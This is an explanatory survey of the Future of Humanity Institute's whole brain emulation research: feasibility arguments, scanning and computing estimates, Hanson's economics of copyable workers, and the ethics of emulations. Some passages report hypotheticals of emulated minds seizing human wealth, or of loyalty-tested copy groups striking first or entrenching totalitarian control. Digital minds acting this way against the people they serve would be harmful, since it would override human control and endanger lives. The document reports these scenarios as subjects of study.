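# Whole brain emulation research at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 to 2012

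## Whole brain emulation and the case that it is feasible

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run it on a computer, where it should behave essentially as the original does. Novelists and philosophers had long explored the idea, usually under the name "uploading", and engineers had written about it since the late 1980s. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, produced the study against which later researchers measure progress.

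The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with an initial three years of funding from the donor James Martin. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and emulation was a smaller project alongside it.

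On 26 and 27 May 2007 FHI held a workshop on what it would take to emulate a human brain. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* notice lists experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The organisers limited the workshop to the technical problem and left out social and economic effects, the philosophy of mind and identity, and ethics, because they thought those debates would go better once people understood the brain better. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist at FHI, and Bostrom then wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report known as the Roadmap, which they describe as a first draft.

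Much of the later work addressed questions the workshop had set aside. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist and FHI research associate who had attended the workshop, published an article on the economics of machine intelligence in June 2008, and the Roadmap followed in October. FHI's conferences in January 2011 and December 2012 were part of its turn towards artificial intelligence. Sandberg's paper on feasibility originated at a conference in October 2011 and was published in 2013. In 2014 he published a paper on the ethics of emulations and an estimate of when they would arrive, which gave a 50% chance by 2064.

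### Emulation, simulation and levels of detail

A simulation reproduces some properties of a system, while an emulation reproduces all the relevant ones. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating its low-level functions. An emulation has to produce the right output through the same internal causes as the original system, which a simulation need not do.

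*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either contain the memory trace or report that it was missing.

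The hard part is deciding which properties are relevant. A model of a computer's bits is enough to emulate it, without modelling the electrons in its circuits, because the logic ignores small variations in voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that a model can leave out the workings below some level of detail because they make no functional difference higher up. Turbulent fluids lack this property, unlike gases. Emulation requires the brain to have such a level somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, and the Roadmap states that proof that it has none would show emulation to be infeasible.

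The Roadmap distinguishes eleven candidate levels, from level 1, which represents the mind as a set of information-processing modules, to level 11, which includes quantum interactions between molecules. The demand for data and computing power rises steeply down the list, but the understanding a modeller needs tends to fall, because basic mechanics is well understood and the functions of whole brain areas are not. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to require a level from 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The estimates for levels 4 to 6, for a human brain running in real time, are as follows:

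| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Neurons, their connections and firing, changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation states in each small compartment of a cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
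| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The years refer to processing power. The earlier date in each pair extrapolates from supercomputer prices, and the later one from the prices of ordinary computers. The figures are rough, and for level 4 the Roadmap's own factors (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an error of that size shifts the date by about five years. The choice of level matters much more, since it can shift the date by decades.

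### The premises, and what would refute them

Sandberg turned the Roadmap's list of assumptions into an argument in "Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation", a chapter in Müller (2013), *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Müller's introduction, the volume presents the papers of a conference held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. The chapter cites a critic, the philosopher Corry Shores, who accepts in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011) that minds emerge from physical processes but doubts several of the Roadmap's other assumptions.

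The argument assumes physicalism, meaning that everything that matters about a brain depends on its physical state. It also assumes that instruments could in principle observe whatever is relevant in that state. The second assumption is specific to emulation. Sandberg notes that if some property essential to the mind could never be observed, nobody could copy a brain, though engineers might still build an intelligent machine another way.

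Sandberg also assumes functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play, so that copying the functional relations also copies the mind. How much this assumption matters depends on the goal. He lists six degrees of success. An emulation might show generic brain activity, the full behaviour of a species, the activity of one individual's brain, or the ability to fill a social role, such as holding down a job. Beyond that, it might have subjective experience, or be the same person as the original. Observers could check the first four, which need no strong metaphysical assumptions. Experience and personal identity are not directly observable, and a critic who rejects functionalism can deny that any emulation has them, however well it behaves.

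Sandberg's most distinctive premise, which he calls non-organicism, is that a team needs to understand the brain's components and their interactions, but not how they add up to thought. His best example is the Visual6502 project, in which enthusiasts wanted to preserve the MOS 6502, an old processor whose surviving design documents were unreliable. They exposed the silicon, photographed it, traced the shapes of the components and used known rules about how these form circuits to derive the wiring diagram automatically. The resulting model runs any program that the original could. No one had to know what a given circuit was for, just as no one has to know what a program is for in order to compile it.

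Sandberg concedes that the analogy makes brain emulation look easier than it is. The chip has 3,510 transistors, all of a perfectly understood kind, and its users knew what it was supposed to do. A team that reconstructed an unknown chip would have trouble telling whether it had succeeded. Emulation aims at structural validity, meaning that the model works the way the brain does, but observers can only establish that its output matches data they already have. Sandberg calls this an open problem and thinks the field will need new testing methods.

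Shores raises another objection to the premise. If the brain is so interconnected that everything in it depends on everything else, as some holists argue, then no layer is basic, and modellers would have to understand the higher levels to program the lower ones. The Roadmap already contains the best reply. If the mind depends on coherent oscillations across large areas of the brain, and those oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not the modeller knows about them. Dense connections alone are therefore no obstacle. Holism would refute non-organicism only if the whole influenced the parts in some way that the local interactions did not already include, or if the levels were so entangled that nobody could specify the parts separately, a possibility Sandberg allows for.

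**Computability and the analogue brain.** Whole brain emulation requires that a digital computer can carry out whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. An important brain function that no digital computer could compute would refute this premise, but Sandberg finds no convincing evidence of one. Emulation also requires that scientists can measure and understand the smallest components of the model. This premise would be false if the physicist Roger Penrose is right that the mind depends on quantum states, because a scan could not recover those states.

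Shores also objects that a digital machine works in steps, whereas much in the brain varies continuously, including the interval between two nerve impulses, the strength of a synapse, and the threshold at which a neuron fires. Sandberg and Bostrom had already argued that every physical quantity in the brain is noisy, so a digital version is no less exact than the original once its steps are smaller than the noise. Shores counters that the noise is useful. He cites work on artificial neural networks in which analogue noise improved learning because errors let the network explore new settings, and he infers that emulation requires continuous variation.

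That inference goes further than the evidence. Noise may well help a brain to learn, but a programmer can add random numbers to a digital model, as the Roadmap proposes. For the objection to succeed, differences too small to stand out from the noise would have to contribute to brain function, and Shores gives no example of this. He adds that neural noise may be "wild" in the sense of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, with extreme events far more common than a bell curve allows and past events affecting later ones for a long time. A naive random-number generator could not reproduce such noise, but other programs can generate noise with both properties.

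**Divergence of the copy.** Even a perfect copy would come to differ from its original. Shores compares the brain to a slot machine. If a replica always gave the same results as the first machine, it would make that machine predictable, but if its results were independent, they would soon differ. He suspects that an attempt to emulate someone might therefore produce a different person. Sandberg agrees that the copy would diverge, since even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, but he denies that this counts as failure. In his view, the copy has to do what the original *might* have done in a similar state, and an emulation that had new experiences and did not change would be a poor one. Shores's point is an objection to the expectation that the copy and the original will remain the same person, and it does not affect the other five degrees of success.

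Sandberg regards scale separation in real neurons as the premise most open to experiment. Researchers trained rats to respond when an electrode stimulated a single neuron, which shows that one cell can affect behaviour. This sets an upper limit on the scale of a model, which cannot safely average over whole groups of cells. The effect was weak, however, and the experiment succeeded in only 5% of trials.

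Sandberg argues from evolution when he turns to processes below the level of the cell. When an impulse reaches a synapse, about 13,000 calcium ions enter on the sending side and about 250 on the receiving side. With numbers this small, chance fluctuations are large, and an animal whose behaviour depended on the exact count would act erratically. Natural selection should therefore have favoured synapses that correct such errors, and there is some evidence that synapses do change strength in discrete steps. Sandberg concludes only that separation at the level of synapses and neurons is "not implausible". His argument makes extreme sensitivity to single molecules unlikely, but a modeller can't use it to decide which chemical details are safe to omit.

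The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome, the anatomical wiring diagram of a brain's neurons, would not be enough to reproduce a mind. The diagram omits serotonin, dopamine, neuropeptides and other neuromodulators, which are chemicals that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations without changing a person's wiring.

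The biology is sound, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed to emulate only the wiring. Level 5 of the Roadmap includes modulation states, and level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Mandelbaum's evidence raises the computing power required from 10¹⁸ operations a second towards 10²² or 10²⁵, and increases the amount that a scan must capture. He replies that going below the neuron gives up the attraction of non-organicism, because the lower the level, the more we need to know. Lower levels do require more data, but a longer list of chemicals is still a list of parts, which can be compiled without a theory of intelligence.

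His second objection concerns consciousness. On what he calls the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended, experience depends on the specific machinery of living brains, so an emulation would have none. Mandelbaum does not endorse the theory but considers it a serious possibility. Motivation seems to involve feeling, he argues, so uploads without feeling might want nothing, believe nothing and do nothing. This follows if an upload copies only the brain's wiring, but not if it also reproduces the causal effects of dopamine and everything else, because whatever drove the original to act would then drive the copy too. A defender of the biological theory may refuse to call the copy's states desires, but the copy would behave the same way, and whether it was conscious would remain an open question.

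**Body, computer and scanner.** The remaining premises are more practical. An emulated brain needs a simulated body and surroundings, and it would be a serious setback if minds depended on the fine detail of either. Sandberg observes that people with severe disabilities still have minds and selves, and Mandelbaum, despite his doubts, also considers the body a minor obstacle compared with copying the brain. Emulation also requires a fast enough computer and a scanner that covers a whole brain at sufficient resolution, which the workshop participants put at 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres for levels 4 to 6. Sandberg expects the scan to destroy the brain. In his view, microscopes could already resolve the finest nerve fibres, but only in tiny volumes.

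### What researchers had mapped, recorded and modelled by 2025

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. As of September 2025, the attempts were still partial. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features and found none that scored highly on all of them. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

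| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Recorded at once | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets from different individuals | About 150 neurons in the head of a moving worm | 136 neurons with a simulated body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | More than 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Single circuits, such as 3,000 neurons involved in eye movement |
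| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain; also a male's entire central nervous system | Whole brain, without telling single cells apart | More than 127,000 neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 1 million neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

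Mapping has advanced furthest. The first worm connectome, from 1986, took 15 years with printed micrographs and coloured pens, and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Software that traces neurons automatically has cut the cost to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. Recording neural activity lags behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving individual cells and impulses, not even in the worm.

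The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can predict a lot about how a brain works. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, and his colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome and the likely transmitter of each neuron. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron of the feeding organ at about the expected rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Those tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied circuits, and the model has no spontaneous activity and almost no neuromodulation.

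Results from the worm suggest the opposite. When another group stimulated neurons one by one and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not follow the anatomical map, because some of them travel outside the synapses. This is experimental support for Mandelbaum's complaint. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides.

The Roadmap named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to slow progress. At least for small brains, computing has turned out to be less of a problem than the shortage of data on how individual neurons behave. The 2025 estimates are that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One advanced graphics processor can deliver that speed, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues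 expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, whereas dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Emulating a human brain will therefore require inferring what each cell does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably even for the 300 neurons of a worm.

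## The economics of copyable workers

Hanson, the FHI research associate, had been writing about the economics of uploading since 1994, before the institute existed. When the Roadmap came out, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. His six-page chapter *The economics of brain emulations* (Hanson, 2009) appeared in Healey and Rayner's *Unnatural selection* (2009), a book based on a 2006 conference in Oxford. FHI's publications list calls the chapter *Economics of brain emulation* and dates it to December 2008. Hanson complained that technologists foresee particular inventions in some detail but rely on amateur intuitions about society to predict the effects.

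He described his alternative at length in a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012). He assumed that emulation works, and set aside when it will arrive and whether emulations are conscious. He treated each em (emulated person) as a black box. In his scenario, firms can copy an em and run it at different speeds, but they can't extract its musical ability, combine parts of two ems or merge copies that have had different experiences. Hanson expected some of this to become possible eventually, but he discussed only the period before then.

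He also assumed competitive markets with little regulation, and looked at the economy after the first upheaval had settled. He wasn't predicting that governments would stay out, but he thought that supply and demand give economists their most reliable forecasts, and that a forecast without intervention is the baseline for judging any intervention.

### Why pay falls to the cost of running a copy

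Today factories turn out machines quickly, but new workers take decades to raise and train. This limits growth, because extra machines add little once each worker has plenty of them. Ems would remove this limit, because a firm that had trained one could copy it onto as many computers as it could get, so labour would grow as fast as machinery. Hanson thought the economy might then double every month or week, instead of roughly every 15 years.

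Pay falls by the same mechanism. If emulations can earn more than it costs to rent the computers they run on, someone can profit by making another copy. Each new copy adds to the competition for work and hardware, which narrows the gap between pay and rent, and people keep making copies until the gap closes. Humans in the same jobs can't charge more than an emulation does, so their wages also fall, to less than a human needs to live on.

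The economy would be large despite low pay, because the number of workers would grow faster than pay fell. In an invented example with a thousand times as many workers, each earning a fiftieth of the old wage, total pay would be 20 times as high. Humans would have to live on shares, land and other property, and those who owned nothing would depend on charity. If the value of those assets kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

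Hanson later gave a rule for an em's pay in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* It has three parts: the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided among the trained copies, and whatever premium it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Per hour of work, that is:

pay = hardware + training cost ÷ (copies × hours each works) + premium

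In another invented example, with no premium, hardware costs $2 an hour, and 1,000 copies that each work 10,000 hours share $1 million of training. Training adds 10 cents an hour, so each em earns $2.10. A single worker with the same training would have to charge $102 an hour. If the price of hardware halves, the copies' pay drops to $1.10. Once enough copies share the training, therefore, pay follows the price of computing.

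The premium is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on how many good candidates there are. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), the book that grew out of this work, Hanson estimated that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. In the example, pay could then be as high as about $8.

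### A few hundred originals and their copies

Firms would want to scan the most capable and conscientious workers, and those who adapted best to life as an em. Hanson suggested in 2012 that, because one scan can supply any number of copies, a few hundred people out of seven billion might be the originals of most of the em population. An em in a meeting with an unfamiliar copy of a worker named George would already know George's history and temperament from other copies of him.

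Hanson assumed that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. An hour of an em's experience therefore costs the same in hardware at any speed, so a firm can get work done sooner without paying more for computing. This would change management. In a firm where every boss has four subordinates, five levels add up to 341 people, with 21 in the top three. One em running 21 times faster could do all 21 of those jobs and would spend much less time in meetings. An em that nobody still wanted to employ could retire at a thousandth of the speed for a thousandth of the cost.

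Copying also lets an em do far more work than it remembers. Hanson's example is a plumber who becomes 1,000 copies at the start of each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers working 2 hours in 24, or about 8% of the time. But together the copies worked 2,000 hours and had only the survivor's 22 hours off, so work took up 98.9% of their combined time. Over a year, he remembers 730 of the 730,000 hours worked.

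The arrangement saves money because a resting em still occupies a computer. An em that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 uses three hours of hardware for every hour of work, which raises the $2 in the pay example to $6. The plumber's copies use 1.011 hours per hour of work, which costs about $2.02. Hanson told io9 that savings of this size would make most em workers short-lived copies. Whether ending a copy is a death is a separate, moral question, but the method also loses whatever those copies have learned. It therefore suits routine jobs better than those in which workers gradually get to know their customers and tools.

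### Consent, regulation and life at subsistence

The wage argument holds even if most people refuse to be copied, because copies of a few hundred capable people who agree can fill the jobs. Hanson also expected some ems to be "open source", meaning that anyone who paid for the hardware could copy them and put them to work. Other ems could then charge only for how much better they were than the open source ones.

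There is some evidence that volunteers would exist. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the question did not cover an em that ends while a copy made earlier carries on, which is what the plumber's copies would have to accept.

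Regulation is a more serious obstacle. Hanson agreed that minimum wages could hold pay up, but he expected employers to evade them by running hidden copies, and places with strict rules to lose out to places without them. He wrote in the book that global limits on copying might work, but would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. The strength of this reply depends on the growth rate. If a permissive country doubles its economy every month, a rival that stands still for a year falls behind by a factor of 4,096. If doubling takes 15 years, the same delay leaves the rival less than 5% behind, and governments have time to negotiate. Anyone who doubts Hanson's growth forecast therefore has reason to doubt that regulation would fail.

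If pay did settle at subsistence, an em would earn just enough to rent a computer with power and cooling. Hanson thinks it could still have a good life. An em need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and beautiful virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the brain. In his book, ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. But with no margin in its pay, an em whose skills went out of date could not afford to run at full speed for long, and would need savings, help from other copies or retirement at a slower speed. Low pay alone wouldn't make an em's life bad, but it would leave the em dependent on whoever controls the hardware.

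### Caplan's criticism

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, reviewed *The Age of Em* for Econlib in June 2016. He asked why firms would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they would not use pain and the threat of death to make ems work. Slaves, unlike free workers, can't quit if their employer hurts them. Caplan's example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to deliver a bomb in time.

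Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He argued that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to ems, and that torture does not motivate them. Caplan rejected the research on motivation because little of it covers slaves. That objection is fair, since employees who can resign are poor evidence about workers who can't. But Caplan's own evidence is no better, since he conceded that slaves under Stalin and Hitler were normally unproductive.

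Caplan thought that ems would be docile slaves and that at least 90% of the book's details were therefore wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions*, on his blog Bet On It, and lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable judgements, or 63%, and attributed six of the disagreements to Caplan's view of ems as robot-like. He asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who fit that description.

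Hanson argued that enslaving ems offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, because an owner has to pay for the same hardware as a free em would. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson had read the historical literature too quickly and got parts of it wrong. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the history, but it shows only that owners would gain little, and ems could still be slaves. Caplan expects that most people won't regard ems as human, in which case the law would not protect them. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned will either have expected decent treatment or have been killed against their will. That is a good reason to expect reasonable terms for the first ems, but a much weaker one for copies that someone makes later from a stored scan.

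Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, given bottlenecks such as zoning laws and natural resources. Hanson had estimated the doubling time in two ways. The first starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took between the same time and ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in one to five weeks. The second assumes that growth will speed up by about as much as it did when farming and then industry arrived, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month.

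Hanson replied that the same objection would have ruled out those earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that overcame the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world. His reply shows that a large jump is possible, but gives little evidence of how large the next one would be. Two past jumps are a small sample, and a printer that makes half of its own parts is weak evidence of how fast chip factories can multiply. The claim that ems would speed up growth is much better supported than any particular doubling time.

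Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their property if ems had ordinary human motives, as Hanson assumes. Hanson hopes ems will leave human owners alone because seizing their wealth would threaten the institutions everyone relies on, the same reason workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings. But fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would be around 40% a year. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan himself expects ems to be too docile to rebel.

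### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Six years before Caplan's review, Shulman argued that competition would favour selfless ems, though they would be loyal to their fellow copies. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Hanson's plumber already needs some of this willingness, and Shulman described several ways in which a group with more of it would outperform ems that care mainly about themselves.

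The simplest method is to save an em at its most alert and make a fresh copy of that state for each short task, deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also try different kinds of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test software changes that mimic drugs or surgery in the same way, though most would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. It could also test copies exhaustively for loyalty and replace them before experience changed their values. Members who trusted one another could then agree not to flood the market with copies, and so earn back the cost of the experiments without relying on patents.

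With pay at subsistence, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid other ems for hardware until those ems could no longer afford to run. Shulman expected the same pressure between states. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other but sure to suffer a retaliation that would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so it would be more willing to strike first.

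Shulman warned that a single superorganism could staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy with copies that never waver. A copy could watch each of the other residents, making a permanent totalitarian regime possible. The same stability could also let two rival governments send joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, to check that neither was developing dangerous weapons. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would prevent them from carrying home military secrets. Such agreements could grow into a global authority able to stop the competition itself. Shulman feared that competition would otherwise push ems into increasingly risky changes to their own minds, until little that humans value was left. He recommended selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, since their values might last.

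Shulman called the paper a very brief sketch, and its argument depends heavily on Hanson's premise of near-perfect competition. If ems earned comfortably more than their hardware cost, a group with a modest advantage would grow richer without driving the others out. Shulman also relaxed Hanson's black-box assumption by letting experimenters alter minds as well as copy them. Altering minds makes large gains more plausible, but it makes stable values less plausible because a change that raises output may also change what the em cares about.

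### *The Age of Em* and Hanson's later view

*The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, and an enlarged paperback followed in 2018. In it, Hanson applied the same method to subjects as varied as cooling pipes, law and courtship. In the book's scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans" (a clan is all the copies of one person), and the typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human. The economy doubles in a month, which at that speed gives an em about 83 years of experience, enough for a career before its job changes. The era lasts only a year or two in human time.

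Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He had told io9 that at past rates of progress, these other kinds would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. Progress has since been far faster, and ordinary software may well replace most human workers before anyone can emulate a human brain. Much of the book's social detail would then not apply, because it assumes that ems have human personalities. The wage argument would still hold because, as Hanson pointed out in 2012, it requires only a machine that factories can make quickly and that can do most human jobs. He later applied for a grant for a three-year study of a world in which AI grows out of the steady accumulation of software, and Open Philanthropy published the application.

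The Foresight Institute lists a recording of Hanson's talk *The Age of EM* (2026), so he was still presenting the scenario that year. A summary of a talk by Hanson (2023) suggests that the era could begin in the next century. But in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, an undated Overcoming Bias post, he writes that he used to expect rapid growth by default, and now expects the economy to decline and innovation to pause for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. He gives human-level AI only an "off chance" of arriving first. He still seems to believe his account of what cheap emulations would do to an economy, but he no longer expects growth to last long enough to make them likely soon.

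## The moral status and treatment of emulations

Hanson could set aside whether emulations are conscious, because firms would copy productive workers either way. The researchers building them would face the question well before anyone scanned a human brain. Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Sandberg expects the earliest attempts to use animals with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and later ones to use mice. An accurate mouse emulation might suffer, and nobody would yet know whether software can. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that progress on this question may have to wait until people can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious or in pain. Even its answer would be weak evidence, since behaviour alone can't settle whether a copy is conscious.

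Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) set out how to treat emulations in the meantime. The paper appeared in a special journal issue. According to Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), the issue's contents came out of the AGI-Impacts conference that FHI held in Oxford on 10 and 11 December 2012. A forum post, *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, lists Sandberg's talk there as "Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Invited talk on ethics of whole brain emulation* (2015) records an earlier talk on the subject at a virtual workshop on 5 June 2010.

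### The principle of analogy

Sandberg starts from the treatment of real animals. Philosophers disagree about why it matters. Immanuel Kant thought that people owe nothing to animals themselves, but that kicking a dog is cruel and therefore wrong. Jeremy Bentham based moral concern on the capacity to suffer, and others point out that animals have desires and lives of their own. Most still agree that animals deserve some care.

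The next premise is that an emulation might have whatever makes the original animal matter morally. This would follow from functionalism, but the argument requires only that it be possible. Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it. Finally, he holds that it is better to be safe than sorry, because carelessness with an emulation that can feel causes real suffering, while needless gentleness with one that can't wastes some effort.

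He concludes that researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as its original and "treat it correspondingly". The paper's abstract calls this a principle of analogy. *Will killing robots be unethical in the future?* (2014), a press article that quotes the paper, also calls it the "principle of assuming the most". The presumption holds only "absent countervailing evidence", as quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*.

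Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already proposed a related principle in "The ethics of artificial intelligence", a chapter they circulated in 2011. They held that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. They argued that denying this would be like treating skin colour as morally important. Unlike Sandberg's principle, theirs can't guide researchers who have no way to find out whether the experiences are the same.

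### Rats, damaged brains and mere models

Sandberg compares a scientist pinching a laboratory rat's tail with one using virtual reality gloves to pinch the tail of an emulated rat. The real rat squeals and runs away, and pinching it is strongly discouraged under the rules on animal research. If the emulated rat's brain activity and behaviour match a real rat's, the principle implies that pinching it is equally wrong. A Kantian could condemn the act even if the emulation felt nothing, because the scientist acts on the same cruel impulse. Sandberg suggests that treating emulations well might then be like treating dolls well, which is compassionate but perhaps not obligatory.

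A programmer can also spare an emulation pain by leaving out the signals that correspond to it. Sandberg thinks such virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, but they won't suit every experiment. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* describes researchers testing a drug's side effects on an emulated hamster. The researchers would learn little if they had removed its pain and nausea. Animals can also suffer without being in pain, for instance from fear or boredom.

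A damaged emulation is harder to judge. If its electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, Sandberg would take that as a sign that the model was not close to the original. Seizure-like activity would also suggest that the emulation was unconscious, but he finds that case more worrying because a model accurate enough to have a seizure may be accurate enough to feel something when the seizure stops.

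The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines could be like infants with severe cognitive disabilities, experiencing their own deficits and having no representative on any ethics committee. An emulation with such deficits should be compared to an injured rat, and rules written for healthy animals would protect it too little. By the same reasoning, an emulated sliver of cortex should be compared to a sliver of living tissue, not to a whole animal.

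Other models may have no experience at all. Sandberg worried about one of them, Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild simulation, because its brain regions formed a fairly complex network, though each had only 21 neurons. But CyberChild doesn't copy an actual infant's brain, so there is no original whose treatment could set the standard for how to treat it. Emulated worms and insects do have originals, but the principle requires little for them, since even strict laboratories place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates.

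One objection to this caution is that emulations are merely models. Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, argues that if concern for suffering leads to enforceable rights for software, we should question whether we have understood animal rights properly. His argument works only if it is absurd to think that software could suffer, which is the point in dispute. A more practical worry is that a full set of welfare rules would remove some of the advantage of replacing live animals with emulated ones, as researchers hope to do.

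Sandberg can answer that the protection is often easy to provide, because programmers can remove pain, and that it ends when evidence shows that a model lacks the relevant mental properties. He has also argued that delay is harmful, because once researchers have decided that a system doesn't matter morally, changing their minds becomes painful and many will have a motive not to.

These replies deal with the charge of wasted effort, but the principle gives a poor result in studies of pain. A researcher who followed it literally would have no reason to use an emulation that might feel pain instead of a live rat that certainly does. Weighting the suffering by its probability would avoid this result, but nobody knows what probability to use.

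Protections modelled on animal welfare law could also have the same gaps. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species most common in research, and that some emulated animals could be excluded too. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would encourage them to look for abuse, though he admits it would also give them a financial interest in finding it.

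Emulated animals will not replace live ones in research at first. In a 2013 talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg noted that scientists will probably need to test real animals to make the emulations accurate. Building the emulations might also involve many failed versions. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it builds Emma, an emulation based on thousands of human brain scans. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million years to become coherent.

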